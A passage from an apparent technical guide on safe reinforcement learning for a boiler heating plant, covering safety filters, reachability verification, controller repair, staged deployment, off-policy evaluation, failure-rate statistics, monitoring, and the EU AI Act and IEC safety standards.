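Markgraf and colleagues also compared treating the filter as part of the environment with making it the last layer of the policy, which lets the training algorithm calculate how each correction depends on the proposed action. They used a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building whose controller balances indoor temperature against electricity cost. With TD3 and no penalties, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum. With suitable penalties, making the filter part of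 the policy usually worked as well or better, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The two arrangements gave the same results with A2C, an algorithm whose policy samples actions randomly from a learned distribution and whose critic estimates only the value of states. An engineer can therefore start by treating the filter as part of the environment and penalizing corrections, since this needs no change to the learning algorithm.

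*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce performance in the long run, although many researchers have assumed that filtering must. A perfect filter always returns a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. An action is safe if it keeps the plant in the largest set of states from which some controller can keep it within its limits forever.

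A safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Any other policy becomes safe once the filter corrects it. The best reward available with the filter therefore equals the best reward of any safe policy. The filter and the plant together also form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such problems also converges with the filter in place.

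The proof assumes that the plant never changes and that every episode starts in a safe state. In practice, the largest safe set is hard to find. Oh and colleagues note that exact methods do not scale beyond six continuous state variables, so they trained networks to approximate the set and the fallback. They tested two filters on two tasks with a simulated car, with five runs per method. The filter that simulated the fallback at every step had no violations, even during training. The filter that relied on the learned estimate had some, but fewer than plain SAC or a standard constrained algorithm. Final rewards with both filters were at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods.

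The car's fallback can always keep it safe by stopping. Shutting down a boiler similarly keeps it below the 85 °C limit, but does not keep the building warm in frost. A plant with both an upper and a lower limit needs a fallback that can keep it within both.

### Proving a policy safe before it runs

Verification checks the policy before installation, across every state the plant could reach. The usual method, reachability analysis, follows whole sets of states through the controller and a model of the plant. Testing follows one trajectory at a time, so it can miss a rare failure that lies between the tested cases.

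Suppose the policy runs the boiler at readings up to 82.5 °C and stops it above that. The building still draws no heat. The analysis starts with all tank temperatures from 82.0 to 83.0 °C and splits this range at 82.5 °C. In the lower half, the boiler runs for one more step, which heats the tank to between 82.9 and 83.4 °C. The boiler then stops, and the leftover heat raises the tank to at most 84.9 °C. In the upper half, the boiler stops at once and the tank peaks at 84.5 °C at most. The policy therefore keeps the tank within the limit from every starting temperature in the range.

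A neural network seldom has such a clear threshold, so the verifier calculates bounds on its output for each small range of inputs. If the bounds don't show whether the network stops the boiler at 82.7 °C, the verifier has to allow for both decisions. Leaving the boiler on leads to $82.7 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 85.1$ °C, so the verification fails even if the real network would have stopped the boiler. A failed verification may therefore be a false alarm, although a successful one covers every state in the model.

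The verifier also has to cover the moments between decisions, when a temperature could rise above the limit and fall back. The sets of possible states it computes usually grow with each step because it rounds them outwards to stay on the safe side. If a step adds no states beyond those of the step before, the proof covers all future time. Practical tools rely on these approximations because exact answers are impossible in general for systems that mix continuous change with switching, as a boiler plant does.

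### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a policy that fails verification changes the whole network and may introduce new failures. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues presented ReachECO, which changes only the decisions responsible for the failure.

The method works on controllers that divide the state space into small cells and take one fixed action in each, so the verifier has no network output to estimate. When the analysis reaches an unsafe state, the software looks for another action in the cell just before it. If no action there helps, it goes back one more step and looks for an action that can be followed by one more safe step. In the heating example, no action works at 84.1 °C, so the software goes back to 83.2 °C and changes that cell's action from "run" to "stop".

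Repairs can conflict because two failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver searches for one set of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original policy. The software then repeats the verification from the earliest step the changes affect. The repair goes into the controller as a small lookup table, and every other cell keeps its old action.

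The tests used three simulated systems. In the cruise-control task, a car has to avoid hitting a slower one ahead. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for all future time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The repair took about 2 seconds when ReachECO was given the set of states in which a crash is unavoidable. It took 19 seconds when ReachECO had to find that set itself and could try only full braking as a repair. With the set supplied, repair changed about 8 per cent of the controller's actions. Retraining controllers of the same type until they passed took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent of the actions. A retraining method that did not have the set never produced a controller that was safe in every test.

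The second system was a spacecraft docking task that needed more than 850 steps of analysis. All three controllers passed, after 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes, and the least safe needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

The third result is the strongest evidence for verification. A controller that steers a car between obstacles had no failures in 1,000 simulated drives, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells, some of which the simulated drives had almost never visited. Those cells may contain a real but rare failure, or the verifier's approximations may have produced a false alarm. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which, but the repaired controller passed verification.

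ReachECO has not yet been applied to anything as complex as a boiler plant. The three systems it was tested on have few state variables, and the search takes much more computation when the right decision comes many steps before the failure. In the larger cruise-control test, the search had to go back at least 11 steps, which was infeasible with a general choice of actions. Dividing each of the heating plant's six observed values into 20 ranges would give 64 million cells, and the observations leave out the heat inside the boilers. The method also needs bounds on the plant's behaviour, which must be worked out for each system. An engineer could more realistically verify the simple fallback and the switching rule, and leave the policy itself unverified.

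### How filters fail

Every guarantee so far depends on a model. Suppose the owner installs a boiler that holds more water, and its leftover heat now warms the tank by 2.2 K after shutdown instead of 1.5 K. A filter that still uses the old figure stops the boiler at 83.5 °C, so the tank reaches 85.7 °C. The software can measure this rise after every shutdown and use the largest recent value, which takes little extra work and catches slow changes.

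A wrong sensor reading is more dangerous because it affects both the policy and the filter. If the top thermometer sticks at 82 °C, the filter calculates a peak of 84.4 °C and keeps allowing another step while the tank heats past its limit. A better barrier function cannot correct this, so the filter needs a second thermometer, and the boiler needs a separate cut-out that stops the burner without using the controller's software.

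Some filters also limit only the controller's command, not its effect on the plant. In the Indiana house, a fixed rule barred both the learned controller and MPC from choosing setpoints below 17 °C. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* states that this kept the house from ever dropping to unsafe temperatures, but the rule only prevents dangerously low setpoints. If the heat pump broke, the house could still get cold at a setpoint of 20 °C.

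Sometimes no safe action exists. If the tank is at 84 °C with a boiler running and the building suddenly stops drawing heat, every action breaks the limit and the projection problem has no solution. Software that then returns an error may leave the last command in force, which is the worst outcome. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) use a fallback policy whenever the search finds no safe action. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a projection layer for power networks that still left voltage violations of up to 0.0104 per unit, about 1 per cent of the nominal voltage. It concludes that such a layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback. On the heating plant, the fallback should stop the boilers and open the radiator valves to keep the excess small.

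A policy and a filter can also work against each other. If the policy proposes running the boiler at every decision, the filter stops the boiler near the limit, the tank cools slightly, and the boiler starts again. Control engineers call this chattering. At 18 minutes per cycle, the boiler would start 80 times a day, and a burner built for 60,000 starts would last about two years. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which here means returning control of the boiler to the policy only when the tank has cooled to, say, 78 °C. Training with the filter and a correction penalty also reduces chattering, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found on their drone.

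Training does not always resolve the conflict between a policy and its fallback. When Cao and colleagues gave a cart-pole policy a target up to 20 centimetres from the position its fallback preferred, replacement interventions became less frequent at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps. The critic's errors rose sharply at the same time, and learning stalled. The same problem could occur if a fallback aims for a very different tank temperature from the policy's.

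A policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it. Such a policy can propose full power at 83 °C without losing any reward, because the filter always corrects the command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept this dependence where the filter stays in service, and suggest the correction penalty to reduce it. On a plant, such a policy should run only while the filter is running. If the filter's process crashes, the PLC should switch to the fallback controller instead of passing the policy's commands straight to the boilers.

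### What safety costs in performance

A filter enforces only the limits its designers put into it, and performance can suffer elsewhere. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, simulated an apartment with an agreement to limit its energy use during certain hours. Their filter first divides the energy still allowed by the time remaining, so 12 kWh with three hours left gives an average of 4 kW. The filter then adjusts its tolerance based on the room temperature and the electricity price.

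With the filter, the apartment met every request from the grid operator. It used less energy and cost less to run than with the same learned controller unfiltered, but it broke the comfort limits slightly more often. Some of the saving probably came from cooler rooms. Meeting the grid operator's requests was easier to guarantee than a tank temperature would be, because the controller sets energy use directly and does not have to predict it.

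On the heating plant, the safety filter leaves some of the tank's storage unused. With exact measurements and a decision every three minutes, the boiler's last running step ends between 82.6 and 83.5 °C, so the tank peaks between 84.1 and 85.0 °C. On average this leaves about 0.45 K unused, or 3 kWh in a 6,000-litre tank. Allowing for 0.5 K more leftover heat than expected leaves about as much again unused. Allowing for a thermometer that may read 2 K too low leaves 14 kWh unused, so a better thermometer would recover far more storage than a better filter.

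## Testing, monitoring and legal duties

A safety filter works only if its sensors, software and PLC work together as intended, and even with a perfect filter the policy can still make bad decisions. The engineer has to check both the filter and the policy on the real plant, where mistakes waste gas or leave a building cold. The sensible way to do this is to give the policy control in small steps and decide beforehand what evidence each step requires.

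### Six steps to full control

The heating plant's policy could go through these stages:

| Stage | What the policy does | Evidence needed to go on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on logs | Receives old readings, and its commands go nowhere | No forbidden or erratic commands over a year of logs, with and without added sensor faults | Any such command (correct and retrain) |
| Hardware in the loop | Commands a real PLC connected to a simulated plant | Every simulated fault brings in the fallback in time | A fault that the fallback misses |
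| Shadow running | Receives live readings, and the software only logs its commands | Weeks of complete inputs and plausible commands, in mild and cold weather | Missing inputs, or readings unlike the training data |
| Advice | Proposes commands that an operator accepts or rejects | Few rejections, each with a reason the engineer has dealt with | Repeated rejections for the same reason |
| Limited authority | Shifts one boiler's setpoint by up to 3 °C while an operator is present | No broken limits, no loss of efficiency, successful takeover drills | A broken limit, or too many fallback takeovers |
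| Full supervisory control | Controls both boilers at all hours | Steady results under monitoring | The same, or a change to the policy, sensors or equipment |

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with agencies from six other countries, recommends a similar order for the early stages. Testing starts on purpose-built infrastructure, moves to more realistic systems with hardware in the loop, and reaches the working plant last. The first tests can be crude because quick repetition matters more than realism at that point.

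Replay catches gross errors with little effort, but it can't show what the policy's commands would have done. Suppose the policy proposes starting boiler 1 at 6:00, and the log shows that the old rules left it off. The recorded tank keeps cooling, so at 6:03 the policy receives readings from a cooling tank, although its command would have started to warm it. After the first disagreement, the replay only tests how the policy reacts to another controller's decisions. Shadow running has the same weakness, but it tests the policy on live data, which may have gaps or differ from the archive, as the fan readings did in the hotel trial.

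A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the real PLC, with its own timers and overrides, while a simulator supplies the readings. The engineer can pull out a network cable, stop the filter's process or hold a thermometer reading at 82 °C without risking a boiler. A real PLC runs at normal speed, so simulating a week of operation takes a week. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up tests that don't need to model physical effects.

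At the advice stage, reviewing each of the policy's 480 daily proposals for 30 seconds would take an operator four hours a day. The software should therefore request approval only for larger decisions, such as starting a boiler or filling the tank overnight. Rejections are more informative than acceptances, since an operator may accept a proposal only because it matches the old routine.

The engineer should set the conditions for returning to shadow running before the trial starts, when nobody has yet invested in its success. If an average of one fallback takeover a month is tolerable, four or more would occur by chance in only about 2 per cent of months at that rate, so four in a month is a reasonable signal to return. If the policy's commands stop arriving or a sensor check fails, the PLC has to switch to the fallback immediately and by itself.

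### Estimating results from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. If it worked well for heating plants, an engineer could estimate a new policy's savings before giving it any control of the plant.

The usual starting point is importance sampling. Gazi and colleagues write the probability of a recorded history as a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability of each action, and the environment's probability of each state and reward. The environment's factors are the same under both policies. When one divides the history's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, they cancel, and only the action probabilities remain. For *n* recorded periods of *H* decisions each, the estimate is

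$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})},$$

where $G_i$ is the total reward in period *i* and $h_{i,t}$ is everything recorded before action $a_{i,t}$. Periods that the new policy would have made more likely count for more. The formula needs no model of the plant, and hidden temperatures in the tank don't invalidate it, provided the old policy chose its actions using only what the log contains. An operator who overrode the controller after hearing a strange noise would break that condition.

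The old policy must also have given some probability to every action the new one might take. A fixed rule does not meet this condition, because it always takes the same action for the same readings.

Even suitable logs run into a second problem, the variance of the product. Suppose the old controller chose between setpoints of 70 and 74 °C by tossing a coin at every decision, and the new policy chooses 70 °C with a probability of 0.8. Each factor is then $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ or $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The average factor is 1, as it should be, but the average of its square is

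$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.6^2 + 0.4^2) = 1.36.$$

The coin tosses are independent, so the average squared weight of a whole period is $1.36^H$, and its variance is $1.36^H - 1$. The number of recorded periods needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to $1.36^H$:

| Length of period | Decisions | Periods needed to match 100 direct trials |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1 | 136 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 2,200 |
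| 2 hours | 40 | 22 million |
| 1 day | 480 | about $10^{66}$ |

Over a full day, nearly all the recorded periods receive a weight close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few that by chance do not. A fitted critic or simulator can replace the weights and give much steadier estimates, but these estimates contain the model's errors.

A better remedy for the heating plant is to randomise less often. Once each midnight, the old controller could choose at random whether to fill the tank for the morning, and otherwise follow its rules. Each day then contributes one factor instead of 480, and a season of 182 days is equivalent to about 134 direct trials. This works only for comparing policies that differ in that one daily choice, and the engineer has to correct for heat left in the tank from the day before. But much of the saving should come from overnight storage, so this comparison may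 matter most.

### How little a clean trial proves

Neither replay nor a measured saving reveals much about rare failures. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of serious failures a day. If failures are independent and conditions don't change, the chance of seeing none in *T* days is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run that long would have only a 5 per cent chance:

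$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the following bounds:

| Time without a failure | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 days | One a day |
| 35 days | One every 12 days |
| A heating season (182 days) | One every two months |
| 30 years | One in ten years |

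A trial as long as the one at the ETA factory, even with no serious failures, therefore could not rule out a rate of one a day. To show that a controller fails less than once in ten years, the owner would have to run it for about 30 years without a failure, which is longer than many boilers last. If it failed once in that time, the trial would have to last 47 years.

A good controller may still fail such a test. If its true rate were one failure in ten years, it would have a 5 per cent chance of running for 30 years without a failure. Even at one failure in a century, the chance would be only 74 per cent.

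Thirty identical plants could supply 30 years of experience in one year, but their failures might not be independent. All thirty would go through the same winter, and a software fault that appears at −15 °C would affect all of them or none. Similarly, 182 clean days on one plant in a mild season provide almost no evidence about how the controller would handle a severe frost, however many decisions it made in that time.

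### What engineering evidence has to add

The way out is to divide a serious failure into events that are easier to test. For the tank to overheat dangerously, the controller has to drive it towards the limit and an independent cut-out has to fail to stop the burner. If the two are independent, the rate of accidents is the product

$$\lambda_{\text{accident}} = \lambda_{\text{demand}} \times p_{\text{cut-out fails}}.$$

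Suppose the controller has run for one season without needing the cut-out. By the rule of three, it could still need it up to six times a year. The engineer then feeds the cut-out a false high reading 300 times, and it stops the burner every time. By the same rule, its chance of failing is at most 1 per cent. Multiplying the two limits gives about 0.06 accidents a year, or one in 17 years. At two minutes each, the 300 tests take ten hours, whereas it would take decades of clean running to show the same accident rate without them.

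This calculation relies heavily on the controller and the cut-out failing independently. If both use the same thermometer, a single stuck reading can defeat both, and multiplying the two figures is wrong. The tests were also done on a new relay, and five years of corrosion could change how it behaves, so someone has to repeat a few of them every year. The engineer also needs a list of possible causes of failure, with a test or an argument for each. A hardware-in-the-loop rig can reproduce a frost or a sudden loss of demand that didn't occur during the trial season, and a proof that the fallback stays within the limits covers every state in its model. These arguments can still be wrong, but an inspector can examine each one separately.

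### Monitoring after launch

Even a sound safety case applies only while the plant resembles the one the engineer tested. Serious failures are too rare to reveal a change in time, since no owner could notice a rise from one accident every ten years to one every five years. Monitoring therefore has to use events that happen often, such as the filter's corrections. If the filter normally corrects five commands a day and the number rises to ten, the difference is clear within a few days.

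A slow loss of efficiency needs a different test. A cumulative sum chart adds up small excesses that would be invisible on any single day:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the percentage by which the day's gas use exceeds the amount predicted from the weather, and *k* is an allowance. Suppose $x_t$ has a standard deviation of 15 per cent on ordinary days, *k* is 2.5, and an alarm sounds when *S* reaches 150. If gas use then rises permanently by 5 per cent, the chart takes about seven weeks on average to detect it, and it gives a false alarm about once in 660 days. Halving the threshold cuts the detection time to three weeks but produces a false alarm about every twelve weeks. A seven-week delay is acceptable if the fault only raises the gas bill, but not if a tank is overheating.

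CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors, and advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Even if a detector gives only one false alarm a week, if a real fault occurs only once in a 26-week season, 26 of every 27 alarms are false.

The agency also recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. On the heating plant, the log should also record the policy's version number, the filter's corrections and which controller was in charge. If the policy chooses actions at random, the log should also include the probability of each chosen action, because off-policy evaluation requires it.

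### Every retraining is a new release

Retraining makes most of the earlier evidence out of date. Strictly, a policy that retrains every night never has more than one day of failure-free operation, so its 95% upper bound under the rule of three is three failures a day. Successive versions are usually similar, which makes that bound too pessimistic, but the similarity needs evidence. A cap on how far each version may depart from the existing controller provides some, as does an independent cut-out that stays the same whatever the policy learns.

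A release includes the network's weights, the input scaling, the mask, the filter's settings and the PLC code. Any of these can change what the plant does, so the engineer should store and test them together. The stage at which a new version restarts testing depends on what changed. New weights can pass the automated replay and hardware tests in days and then run in shadow beside the old version. A new boiler requires recalibrating the simulator and starting again from the first stage.

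Training and operation can overlap. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which one version stays in service while its developers analyse the data it has collected, and people review the results before the next version replaces it. On a plant, this means the policy in service changes only when a reviewed version is released, even if learning continues in the background.

If a supplier provides the controller, the contract has to give the owner the same control. CISA suggests requiring the supplier to describe the AI features explicitly, notify the owner if it discovers that the AI may act wrongly, and let the owner switch those features off. It also tells owners to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. An automatic update over such a connection could replace the tested policy with an untested one.

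### Operators who have to take over

An operator may distrust a learned controller even when it works. Lademann and colleagues observe that explaining individual commands doesn't solve this, because the whole pattern of operation can look unfamiliar. For example, when the ETA factory's policy left one heat and power unit idle, an operator could not easily have told whether this was a clever strategy or a fault.

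It helps to show operators the controller's plan as well as its command, for instance "filling the tank until 5:00 for the morning demand", which they can check against the tank's temperature. CISA considers it an open question whether more elaborate explanation tools are good enough for industrial plants.

Operators can also trust the AI too much, and those who rarely run the plant themselves lose the skill to do so. CISA recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses. Running the heating plant on its old rules one day in ten would keep staff in practice, test the fallback regularly and provide about 18 days of current baseline data over a 182-day season. With a daily variation of 15 per cent, the standard error of the measured saving would be just under 4 per cent.

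The engineer must also work out how much time an operator has to react. If both boilers stop and the tank can cool by 20 °C before its water is too cold, it can supply 140 kWh of heat. That lasts four hours at 35 kW, which is long enough for a person to respond. But near its upper temperature limit, the tank can reach the last safe switching point within three minutes, so protection against overheating can't depend on an operator.

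### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its main duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, as published by Springlex (2024), includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a controller in one of these supplies is high-risk under this entry therefore depends on what counts as a safety component.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) rewrote that definition. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of, for example, performance optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points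 out that considering the consequences of failure can bring in systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

A policy that only minimises the heating plant's gas cost has no safety purpose. If the plant has an independent cut-out, the policy's failure would waste gas or let the building cool, which is a nuisance in an office but could be dangerous in a hospital in January. A safety filter that contains a learned network clearly does have a safety purpose, because it exists only to prevent harm. This is another reason to keep learned parts out of the protective layer.

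The European Commission's draft guidelines narrow the high-risk category further. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the operator must be a "critical entity" designated under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in a city's heating network but not in a private boiler room.

None of the published examples quite fits a learned supervisory controller. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts electricity demand while separate systems handle safety. The heating policy acts directly on equipment, as the traffic-light AI does, but separate systems handle safety. The page's only heating example is a patrol robot, which is not high-risk because it can't intervene. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on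 the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), published on 27 July, they begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. They also moved machinery to its own safety law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028.

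From those dates, a supplier of a high-risk controller will need measures including risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale. A system already in service before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Retraining makes that exemption uncertain. Under Article 43 of the Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning are not substantial if the supplier planned and documented them at the first assessment. Routine retraining under a written procedure therefore looks legally safer than an improvised redesign.

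Companies that supply or use AI systems of any risk class must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level. An obvious way for a plant owner to meet this duty is to train the operators who may have to take over from the controller.

### Standards and government guidance

Functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, has its own standards. The most general, IEC 61508, covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as the burner's cut-out. It sorts these functions into four levels by how often they may fail. A function that is seldom needed must fail on average less than once in ten demands to meet the lowest level, and less than once in 100 to meet the next. Passing 300 tests would not by itself qualify the cut-out for either level, because the standard also governs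 how the manufacturer designs and documents it.

A learned supervisory controller can stay outside the safety functions, as most ordinary control systems do. The safety analysis must then not assume that the controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. This restriction is sensible because demonstrating even that rate would take 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure. But the standard's 2010 edition predates deep reinforcement learning and offers no method for judging a trained policy. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance but sets no requirements. It discusses both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. The second arrangement suits the heating plant.

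CISA finds that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing rather than industrial control. Its own guidance is voluntary and covers reinforcement learning as a form of machine learning, but the examples it gives for the supervisory level are systems that analyse data and alert or advise people. For AI that acts on equipment directly, CISA recommends limiting control without a human in the loop and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

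When a plant's controller makes a decision every three minutes, the realistic way to follow that advice is to have a person approve unusual decisions and to rely on automatic protection for the rest. The guidance does not specify an acceptable failure rate for such a controller or a minimum length for its trial, so the owner and the engineer have to set both, preferably in writing and before the first test.
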